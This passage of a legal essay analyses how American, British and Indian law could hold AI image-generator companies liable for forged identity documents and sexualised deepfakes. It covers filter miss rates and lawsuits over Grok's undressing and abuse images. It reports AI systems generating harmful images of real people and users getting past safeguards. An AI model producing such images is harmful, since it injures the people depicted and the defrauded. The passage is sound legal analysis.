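Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result for different reasons. She objected that the earlier cases had left room for other kinds of secondary liability, including under the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting. Under those rules, a court can sometimes infer intent when a person knows that a consequence is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Cox did not know enough for a court to do so, because a notice identified only the household's connection, which any family member or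 a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used. Some of Cox's connections served whole universities and hospitals.

Sotomayor's reasoning would be less favourable to an AI company. A ChatGPT user has an account, and OpenAI's monitor examines both his request and the finished picture. If the company's staff learned that one account had ordered a fake licence every evening for a month, and left the account open, the company might know enough for Sotomayor to infer intent. Under Thomas's test, that knowledge would still not be sufficient. Ochoa criticises the majority on this point. He argues that Sony had no further contact with people who bought a Betamax, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with each user and can end it when it learns what the user is doing.

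AI companies began to rely on *Cox* almost at once. OpenAI asked a New York court to reject claims by the New York Times and other publishers that it had contributed to infringements by ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the publishers agreed to give up those claims, so Judge Sidney Stein dismissed them without ruling on OpenAI's argument. The dismissal therefore sets no precedent, though it is telling that well-funded plaintiffs gave up the claims.

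Nvidia had less success arguing that its toolkit for building language models was a general-purpose product, like Cox's internet service. The toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books, and in May 2026 a California judge let the authors' claim proceed because those scripts plausibly had no lawful use. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses that the ruling was based only on the authors' allegations, which they had not proved. Still, a company that added a "make me a driving licence" button to an ordinary image app could expect to face the same argument that the button had no lawful use.

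The Midjourney case may produce a more direct answer. The studios replied that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious liability claim in its motion and that their complaints were full of evidence of Midjourney's intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arranging the handover of Midjourney's training data at the end of September. The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion.

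### Helping someone commit a crime

A company that helps a forger can face criminal charges as well as a civil suit. Section 2 of title 18 punishes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves. One federal appeals court, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), called aiding and abetting "the criminal counterpart to contributory infringement".

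To convict a helper, prosecutors must prove that he did something to further the crime and that he intended it to succeed. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that the helper must take part in the crime as "something that he wishes to bring about", and courts still use his formula. A seller of laminating machines who is indifferent to how buyers use them does not meet it. Two recent unanimous Supreme Court decisions show how hard it is to prove that a company with many ordinary customers does.

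*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one of the dead sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that allows civil suits against people who aid terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The platforms were open to almost anyone, and their recommendation software treated the group's posts like any others. The companies' failure to stop the group did not amount to taking part in the attack.

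*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the forgery problem, because the Court applied the principles of federal criminal aiding law. Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. A statute bars most suits against gun makers over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to show that the makers had themselves broken the law by aiding the dealers' illegal sales. The Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. The makers might know that some dealers break the law and not care, but that does not mean they want the illegal sales to happen. Mexico also complained that the makers had not made serial numbers harder for criminals to remove, but the Court did not accept that this omission made them accomplices. A company that left a passport filter out of its image generator could make much the same argument.

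Neither decision protects a seller who keeps supplying a particular criminal customer. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have used lawfully. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". An AI company that knew about the licence-a-day account would be in roughly the gun-shop owner's position, so the law on its criminal liability is less settled than *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* suggest.

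Secondary liability also requires that someone else has done wrong. In 2025 a court dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic, but allowed them to try again, because they had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt its model for song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises the ruling. An audit in which testers obtain fake passports has a similar weakness as evidence that a company is an accomplice, because it shows what the generator will draw but does not identify a forger the company helped.

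### The filter as evidence of good faith

On this view, a tool needs no filter to be lawful, but a company still has a legal reason to pay for one, because intent can be disputed in court and a filter is good evidence. If a prosecutor claimed that OpenAI wanted its customers to forge licences, the company could point to its prompt checks, its monitor and the legitimate pictures it blocks by mistake. Thomas gave Cox credit for such efforts, even though they were feeble. Cox had sent warnings, suspended service and terminated some accounts.

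A company that does nothing about infringement can still face claims after *Cox*. A photographer sued Twitter, now X, after it allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Six days after the Supreme Court's decision, a California judge allowed all of his copyright claims to proceed. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the ruling as provisional. It is also hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability. But it suggests that judges will look for ways to treat companies that tried to discourage infringement differently from those that didn't.

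The company's sincerity matters much more here than the filter's accuracy. A filter that misses 5% of forged-document requests is about as good a sign of honest intentions as one that misses 1%, and the misses are accidents either way. A filter would not protect a company that also advertised its generator as a way past identity checks, just as "a joke for friends" did not protect OnlyFake.

Another argument against basing liability on knowledge is that it would give a company's lawyers reason to discourage testing of its filters, since each test would add to the evidence that the company knew some forgeries succeed. A rule based on whether the company encouraged forgery would let it study its filters' failures without increasing its legal risk.

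The same rule also removes much of the pressure to fix them. Sotomayor warned that internet providers no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary copyright liability, "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". In 1998, Congress had protected providers from certain copyright claims if, among other things, they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. According to MSK, a law firm, Cox's own lawyer conceded at the oral argument that this protection would do nothing under the rule Cox was asking for. Baker Botts, another firm, still advises providers to keep their policies, because dropping them could support other theories of liability and might provoke Congress to act, but those risks are only a weak reason to have good safeguards rather than minimal ones.

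### A forgery statute and a machine that draws

The copyright decisions do not bind a court in a forgery prosecution. They interpret a doctrine that judges developed because the Copyright Act does not specify who is liable for someone else's infringement. Thomas's main reason for keeping the doctrine narrow was that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability expressly when it wants it. Congress has done so for forged documents. It punishes accomplices under section 2 and those who make or supply document-making implements under section 1028 itself. A judge who followed Thomas's reasoning would apply those provisions as written and would not need *Cox*'s two-part test.

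The result might be similar, because the statute's test for an implement, "specifically configured or primarily used", resembles the requirement that a service be tailored to infringement, and both rules require intent. A later section discusses Congress's example of a photocopier, which bears on how to read the phrase. For a defendant accused of aiding a forger, *Smith & Wesson* would probably be more useful than any of the copyright cases.

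The view also depends on somebody being able to catch the user. Breyer could point to thousands of lawsuits by the American record industry against people who shared music. He cited survey data showing that the number of people downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in the year after the first suits. A forger on ChatGPT leaves an account and perhaps a payment record, which the police can ask for if they know where to look. But the account may be under a stolen name, and someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no account at all, so a defrauded bank may never find the person it has a good case against.

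The harder problem for this view is that an image generator can produce much of the forgery itself. A video recorder copies the broadcast the viewer picks, and Cox's cables carried files that other people had made. Breyer's defence of the *Sony* rule rested on the difference between producing copying technology and doing the copying: a company that produces the technology, he wrote, "does not himself engage in unlawful copying". Someone who asks an image generator for a California licence may supply only a name and a selfie, and the model fills in the layout, typefaces, seal and background pattern. Nazarenko had to supply all of these when using Photoshop.

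Copyright owners are already using this difference. A statement quoted by CBS News describes *Cox* as a narrow decision about companies that do not themselves "copy, host, distribute, or publish" infringing material. The studios suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo, allege that its pictures often contain costumes, backgrounds and other details that the user did not request. MiniMax's co-defendant, Nanonoble, invoked *Cox* in its motion to dismiss, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026), but the judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the contributory claim survived because the defendants had advertised Hailuo with pictures of the studios' own characters, which is inducement under *Grokster*.

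The claim that the company had infringed directly by generating the pictures also survived. Advertising a general-purpose tool innocently would not defeat that claim, because direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. Section 1028 does require knowledge, so even if a court accepted that the company as well as its customer had produced the fake licence, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew what it was producing.

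## The view that the company whose model draws the document is its maker

Suppose a customer gives a print shop his photograph and asks for a California driving licence with a false date of birth. The clerk picks the typefaces, draws the seal and prints the card. The customer and the clerk have both committed a crime, and an American court could also hold the shop responsible because the clerk made the card as part of his job.

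The argument for treating an AI company as the forger is that a print shop that makes fake licences should not escape liability by replacing its clerk with software. The user of an image generator supplies a sentence and perhaps a selfie. The company's model, running on the company's computers, composes the rest and returns a finished licence. The company is therefore more like the print shop than like Adobe, which only sells Photoshop. No prosecutor seems to have charged an AI company on this theory, but the wording of section 1028 supports much of it.

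### Producing a document

The statute applies to "whoever" produces a false identification document, and in federal statutes that word normally includes corporations. The definition of "produce" in the text on govinfo lists "alter, authenticate, or assemble" only as examples, so the word also has its ordinary meaning of bringing something into existence. An image generator does this when it draws a licence from a description, and it alters a document when a user uploads a real licence and asks for a new date of birth. The definition does not require the producer to have thought of the document or to want it made.

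A genuine licence that someone has altered counts as false only if the change was "for purposes of deceit". A user who alters his licence to appear 21 has that purpose and the company normally doesn't, but the statute does not specify whose purpose counts.

Sending the picture to the user is probably a transfer, since the section covers electronic transfers. The offence of trafficking in false authentication features might also apply. Authentication features are the holograms, seals and codes that an issuing authority uses to tell real documents from fakes, and the offence covers supplying false ones for anything of value, perhaps including a monthly subscription. A convicted company can be fined and made to forfeit personal property used in the offence, which could include its servers if the provision is read literally.

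The company's best reply is that the user produced the licence, using the model as a tool. Courts have reached different results in similar copyright disputes over automated systems. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), Cablevision's cable customers pressed a button at home to record programmes on the company's servers. A federal appeals court held that the customers made the copies, much as people do when they work the machines in a copy shop. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a company streamed broadcast television to its subscribers. The Supreme Court held that the company itself performed the programmes, even though its equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the answer should depend on who chose the content, and he thought the subscribers did.

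An image generator is a hard case for Scalia's test because the user chooses the type of document and the face, while the model determines nearly everything else. Cablevision's customers, by contrast, recorded programmes that already existed.

A court does not have to choose a single producer. Under section 2(b) of title 18, a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is as guilty as if he had done it himself. This covers a user who gets an unsuspecting company to draw a forged licence, so calling the company a producer would not weaken the case against the user. Nor would it be enough to convict the company, which must also have acted knowingly.

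### What a company knows about one picture

The print shop is guilty because of what its clerk did and knew. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that Congress could make a corporation criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. When a server draws a licence and no employee sees it, the company has produced the document, but a court has no clerk whose knowledge it can attribute to the company.

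That knowledge has to cover the facts that make the document a forgery. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court interpreted section 1028A, a companion offence that shares section 1028's definitions. A worker had given his employer counterfeit cards bearing numbers that belonged to real people. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. If courts read section 1028 the same way, prosecutors will have to prove the company knew it was producing something that looked like a government document, not just that it knew it was running an image generator.

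Published tests show only that a generator sometimes complies. In the earlier invented example, a filter let through 989,812 requests, ten of them for forgeries, so about 1 in 99,000 delivered pictures was a forgery. At that rate, the 4 billion images people make with OpenAI's tools each week would include about 40,000 forgeries. The managers could be practically certain that forgeries were going out every day without knowing which pictures they were.

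Treating that kind of certainty as knowledge of each forgery would be a large step. A big bank knows that some of today's transfers are laundering money, and a courier company knows that some of its parcels contain drugs, but prosecutors don't charge them with knowing offences on that basis alone. The counterargument is that the AI company made the licence, whereas the courier company did not make the drugs. That is a good reason to call the AI company a producer, but it does not show that anyone there knew what the model was producing.

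A report about a particular user is stronger evidence of knowledge. Suppose a bank sends OpenAI a fake licence that still carries OpenAI's watermark, and OpenAI traces it to an account. The staff now know that their model made the licence, but they learned this too late to have made it knowingly. If they leave the account open and the user generates another fake licence, a prosecutor can name employees who knew what that user was doing with the model.

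Logs are harder to classify. They may contain every request word for word, but a record that nobody has read is not obviously knowledge. Some courts let a jury add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved this when it upheld a bank's convictions for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of the approach. Even where judges accept it, it only combines what people know, so it could not supply knowledge of a picture nobody has looked at. It could, for example, combine an engineer's knowledge that the filter misses one state's licences with a support worker's knowledge that a customer keeps ordering them.

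Even if no employee sees a picture, the company's monitoring program may label it "realistic driving licence" and let it through because the user mentioned a film. American law has no settled rule on whether that label counts as the company's knowledge. Singapore's highest court dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price with no person watching. The majority decided what a party had known by looking at the programmer's state of mind.

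On that approach, the company does not knowingly produce a forgery that its filter misses, because the people who built the filter meant it to block such pictures. But people who write a rule allowing realistic licences for films know that the system will draw them. The offence of producing a false document requires no intent to deceive, so the company may face more legal risk from the exceptions it makes on purpose than from the forgeries its filter misses.

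### Deliberately not knowing

The Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings, and copied most of it. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's.

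The Court took the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law and gave it two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had done both. The Court rejected a looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, which would expose an AI company to a much greater risk of liability.

The company does not believe the probability is high for a picture chosen at random, since it is only 1 in 99,000. It could believe this about a smaller group of pictures, such as those from an account that has already ordered twenty licences, or those made with a prompt that its own investigators have found on a fraud forum.

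The company must also have done something to avoid finding out, beyond merely failing to look. Telling staff to stop testing passports after an embarrassing result, or deleting an account's records when a bank complains, would come much closer to meeting this requirement. A company that keeps no records because its business customers want confidentiality has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is weak evidence of avoidance by a company that tests its own filters and publishes the miss rates.

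The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses the worry that liability based on knowledge would discourage companies from testing. If a lawyer advises a company to stop looking for forgeries because it will probably find some, that advice may itself be evidence of wilful blindness. The doctrine is harder to apply to a company that never started testing.

### Whether a filter helps the company

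A company that builds a passport filter expects people to ask for passports, and a prosecutor could point to that. But expecting such requests in general is different from knowing that a particular picture is a forgery. OpenAI's published miss rates already show that it knows some forbidden pictures get through, so the filter itself adds little to the case against it.

The filter also gives the company a defence for the pictures that passed. If its monitor examined a licence and wrongly classified it as a harmless illustration, the company had some reason to think the picture was innocent. A company with no filter has no such reason, although it still may not have known what its model was drawing. If liability depends only on knowledge, a company without a filter may therefore be no worse off than one with a filter, which is awkward for anyone who wants section 1028 to make companies improve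 their safeguards.

A filter weakens the company's legal position if it flags a picture as a likely forgery and the company delivers it anyway. Suppose a filter scores each picture from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a genuine document and blocks anything above 90. The company's tests show that four out of five pictures scoring between 80 and 90 are convincing licences, but it keeps the threshold at 90 because a lower one would annoy too many customers. It then has a written record that each picture in that range is probably a forgery. The company could reply that every filter needs a threshold and that a lower one would block more innocent requests. A jury might accept that, but the company could not claim that it had no idea what it was sending out.

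Improving a filter after a fraud is less risky. In a civil suit, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would generally stop a defrauded bank from using the improvement to prove that the company was at fault. The rule does not exclude evidence about the filter that was running when the model drew the fake.

### Section 230 and generated pictures

When someone sues an American internet company over material its users have posted, the company usually relies on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied, so it protects the company only if the information came from someone else.

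The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website and its user can both be responsible for the same material, and the website then loses its protection for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court applied this to a site for people seeking flatmates. The site had no protection for questions that made users state their sex and sexual orientation, because it had helped develop the allegedly unlawful part of each profile. It kept its protection for whatever users chose to write in a blank comments box.

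A forged licence seems closer to the questionnaire in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, which the site wrote, than to the comments box, which users filled in. The licence is unlawful because it resembles a government document, and the model supplied the seal, layout and background pattern that create the resemblance. An AI company could reply that the user had the unlawful idea and the model was a neutral tool for carrying it out. That reply is stronger when a user uploads a finished fake and asks only for sharper text.

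At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI that generates poetry goes beyond picking or digesting other people's content, and he assumed for the sake of argument that section 230 would not protect it. The Court decided the case without ruling on the point. The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, could lead to a ruling. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, wrote that one of them, brought by three Tennessee teenagers, could test section 230.

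Section 230 does not affect a prosecution under section 1028, because it expressly exempts the enforcement of federal criminal law. It matters more to a state prosecutor using a state forgery law, or to a bank suing for its losses, because it overrides inconsistent state law. Basing the suit on a federal crime might not help the bank, because a federal appeals court held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that the exception for criminal law does not extend to civil claims.

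### Who makes Grok's pictures

The litigation over sexualised images is the closest test so far of who makes a generated picture. xAI, which Musk merged into SpaceX in February 2026, is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, though most of the cases still use the old name. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, from December 2025 all users of the social network X could generate images with Grok. A user could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit someone's photograph, and Grok replied publicly with the result. Many people asked it to remove women's clothes. The company restricted the feature on 8 January.

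A class action filed in California later that month attributes the act to Grok. The lead plaintiff posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had "transformed her image and posted it publicly", according to Hendrix's *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* (2026). The complaint also alleges that xAI knew of the danger and failed to add safeguards, Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports. The judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that ruling did not settle who made the pictures.

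The Tennessee teenagers' suit concerns sexual abuse images made from photographs of children. It alleges that xAI knows people use Grok to make such images and that it lacks safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026). By July the suit had expanded and also named Stability AI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI is best known for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. If the claims against it concern pictures made that way, the plaintiffs will find it harder to argue that the company drew them.

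The company states its defence most explicitly in London, where Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing it for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. In its written defence of 29 October, the company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" and that the pictures it left online were obviously fictitious and so could not breach her privacy. Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests "to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) calls the case one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system.

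In July, xAI took the argument that users are responsible further by suing one. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The defendant, Terry Harwood, was already facing criminal charges in South Carolina. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI is relying on its terms of service to seek what his victims' lawsuits cost it.

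The complaint against Harwood calls Grok a "tool" but also describes how closely xAI watches its users. In 2026 the company had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material, reports it credits with at least 244 arrests. These figures support xAI's claim to act in good faith, but they also make it harder for the company to argue that it cannot tell what its users are making. One plaintiff in the children's case alleges that when xAI reported her stepfather, it sent only the photograph he had uploaded, and later ignored a police request for the thousands of pictures Grok had made from that photograph.

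### A law that does not ask who made the picture

Minnesota has tried to avoid the dispute with a law that, since 1 August, has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users create certain intimate images. The law covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each access, download or use. xAI sued to block the law, complaining of "strict liability and no safe harbor", according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). Under strict liability, the state does not have to prove what the company knew.

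In that case both sides describe the user as the creator. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that Grok's image generator is a tool and that the law therefore regulates a product feature, not speech. It quotes xAI's own phrase, "images and videos that users create". Minnesota does not need to prove that xAI is the maker, because under its law providing the tool is enough.

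In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban because xAI had sued too late and had not shown irreparable harm. Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026) quotes him describing the law as a choice to prohibit "the provision of AI tools to users who create such images", but he did not base his decision on that description. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

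Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok on 23 November under their existing consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering it without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia up to $2,500. X's safety team answered that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. Both cases were unresolved in early December.

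### From Grok to a forged licence

If a court holds that xAI makes the pictures Grok draws, much of the court's reasoning would also apply to a forged licence, because in both cases the user describes a picture and the model draws it. Asato's point about rewritten requests could apply too. ChatGPT's language model can expand a brief request before passing it to the image generator, so the company's software may write the words that the generator follows.

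The defence that a picture is obviously fictitious would not help much, because a forger needs a licence that looks real. A licence that no reasonable person would take for a government document is probably not a "false identification document" and so would not need the defence.

Evidence that the company knew of the misuse would be much harder to find for forged documents than for Grok's pictures. Grok posted many of its pictures in public, and the people in them complained. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying that the companies promoted the missing safeguards as "spicy mode". A general-purpose tool's maker does not advertise it for forgery, and the tool returns a forged licence privately to a user who has good reason to keep quiet. The bank he deceives may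 never discover which model drew it.

The Grok suits are also civil cases, in which claimants generally have to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. A prosecutor using section 1028 would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew what it was producing. A state could remove the need to prove knowledge by copying Minnesota's approach and penalising any company that lets users create realistic identity documents. Such a law would cover a props designer's fake licence as well as a fraudster's unless it exempted films. With that exemption, the company would have to work out whether a user was a props designer or a fraudster.

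## The view that a tool is lawful only with reasonable safeguards

Negligence law lies between punishing only knowing forgery and penalising a company whatever it knew. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), the owner of a Washington apartment building had cut back its security while robberies and assaults in the hallways increased. After an intruder attacked a tenant, a federal appeals court held the owner liable for its own failure to take reasonable precautions, although the intruder had committed the crime.

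The third view treats an image generator the same way. The user who orders a fake California licence commits the forgery, and the company is at fault if it did not take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse. The company cannot defend itself by showing that most customers want birthday cards, just as the landlord could not by showing that most people in the hallway lived there. A court also does not have to decide whether the company or the user drew the licence.

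The best argument for this view is that the other two give a company little reason to be careful, since it may face no penalty under either for leaving out the filter. A company that hosts its own model sees both the request and the finished picture before any bank does. After Musielak's fake passport circulated in 2025, no large provider can plausibly say that it did not foresee the problem. Banks are supposed to look for forgeries too, but a bank and a provider can both be careless about the same fraud.

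### How much care is reasonable

Judge Learned Hand, whose definition of aiding and abetting American courts still use, also wrote a formula for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

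The earlier example of a million requests, 200 of them for forgeries, shows how this might work for a filter. Suppose one forged licence in ten leads to a $2,000 fraud, each false alarm causes an innocent user annoyance valued at $1, and running a filter costs a tenth of a cent per request. A moderate filter catches 190 forgeries and blocks about 100 innocent requests. A stricter one costs the same to run and catches 195 forgeries, but blocks 9,998 innocent requests.

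| Change | Fraud prevented | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| From no filter to the moderate filter | 190 × 10% × $2,000 = $38,000 | $1,000 to run it, plus $100 in false alarms |
| From the moderate filter to the stricter one | 5 × 10% × $2,000 = $1,000 | $9,898 in false alarms |

On these figures, a company is careless if it has no filter, but it can reasonably decline to install the stricter one. So a duty of reasonable care need not lead companies to block everything that resembles a licence.

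All the prices are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The result also depends on what blocked forgers do next. If more than about 97% of them got an equally good fake from another tool, even the moderate filter would cost more than it saved.

### India's rule on false documents

India has written a version of this view into law, and that law names forged documents. On 10 February 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended the country's IT Rules, which set the duties of internet companies, and the changes took effect ten days later. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected two places where the amendment notification had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code.

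The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic pictures, sound and video made or altered by computer. Under Rule 3(3), a company whose service can create or spread such material must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing any that is unlawful. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) lists four categories that the rule names: content that creates false documents or false electronic records, sexual abuse material and other sexual content, material about explosives and weapons, and deceptive depictions of people or events.

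The rule binds "intermediaries", which Indian law defines as those who store, send or provide services for electronic records on someone else's behalf. This plainly covers a social network, but it is less certain that it covers the company behind an image generator. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) that the rules include AI generation tools by implication and so blur what an intermediary is. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that the same duties apply to data centres, model developers and consumer apps, although firms further up the supply chain often cannot see what users make. That objection does not apply to the operator of a hosted product such as ChatGPT, which can see what its users make.

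The definition of synthetic material does not clearly cover forged documents. The material must depict an "individual or event" so realistically that people could mistake it for real. A fake driving licence has a portrait, so it arguably depicts an individual, but a fake birth certificate usually depicts nobody. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026), MeitY's published answers to common questions nevertheless treat fake certificates, fake official letters and forged IDs as unlawful synthetic material. Those answers are only guidance, and a court could read the definition more narrowly.

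Routine or good-faith work on documents, presentations and training materials is also exempt. The exemption, which the legal news service SCC Online (2026) reproduces almost word for word, extends to "illustrative, hypothetical, draft, template-based or conceptual content". It would protect someone who asks for a specimen licence for a training manual, but not if the work results in a "false document or false electronic record", so whether it applies depends on what makes a document false.

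Under India's penal code, the probable source of the phrase, making a false document requires acting dishonestly or fraudulently. If the rule carries the same meaning, a picture made as a film prop is not a false document, but an identical one ordered by a fraudster is. This is more lenient to props designers than section 1028, which can cover a joke licence. But it requires a company to block pictures based on the user's motive, which its software cannot detect.

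Material outside the forbidden categories must carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata identifying the service that made it. MeitY's draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the ministry dropped that figure from the final version. A service cannot label forbidden material instead of blocking it, because the labelling duty applies only to permitted material. Still, a licence with "AI-generated" printed across it would be unlikely to pass as genuine.

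### What a company loses

Bhatia (2026), in *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook*, points out that the amendment sets no new penalties. A company that fails in its duties can instead lose the protection of section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields intermediaries from liability for what other people put on their services. Bhatia adds that the ministry may order internet providers to block a service that does not comply.

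Losing section 79 protection under the rule would be very serious for a social network, but it may matter much less for an image generator company, which may never have had that protection. The section protects a company only for third-party information, and generally only if the company did not select or modify it. A model that fills in the seal, typefaces and background pattern of a licence has arguably done both.

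If a company loses its safe harbour, a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence, and forgery under the Indian code requires dishonest or fraudulent intent. A blocking order is therefore probably a stronger threat to a hosted image generator than the loss of safe harbour.

The user faces a more immediate risk. A company that discovers a violation can suspend his account while preserving the evidence. Other law may also require it to disclose his identity to a victim, who could presumably be someone whose name appears on a forged licence.

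There seems to be no public record of MeitY enforcing the false-document category against an image generator. Nishith Desai Associates mention a notice that the ministry sent to Grok before the amendment, but in connection with the duty to report offences. On 30 March the ministry published a second set of draft amendments, which Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) criticises as a risk to privacy and free expression.

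### The government's reasons and the case against the rule

MeitY justifies the amendment by the growing misuse of synthetic media to mislead people, harm them, violate their privacy or threaten "national integrity", according to the public information portal Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reports that a senior official answered worries about feasibility by arguing that large platforms already have sophisticated detection tools and that the rules only require detection they already do. This is a fair point about the largest companies, which do run filters, but it does not address the small ones.

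The human rights organisation WITNESS, which has worked on manipulated video for nearly a decade, made the most detailed criticism. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), WITNESS accepts that India has the right to regulate synthetic media and welcomes the exemption for routine editing, but objects that Rule 3(3) requires filtering for violations of "any law for the time being in force". The four categories the rule names are only examples, so a company would have to screen pictures against the whole of Indian law. Users whose pictures are blocked receive no notice and cannot appeal.

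WITNESS also argues that detection tools are too unreliable to support a legal duty. Its work found that they perform inconsistently across types of file and content, so platforms may flag genuine footage of abuses as synthetic and let good deepfakes through. This objection is strongest for a social network that has to decide whether an uploaded video is real. It is weaker for an image generator, whose operator already knows that the picture is synthetic and only has to detect a driving licence in it. The lack of notice and appeal is a serious problem in both cases, particularly for the props designer.

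WITNESS would limit compulsory filtering before publication to types of content that cause irreversible harm and that established methods can detect, such as known child abuse images. Forged documents would probably fall outside that limit. The group would rather require model developers to attach a record of origin to a picture when it is made, but this would not stop the forgery.

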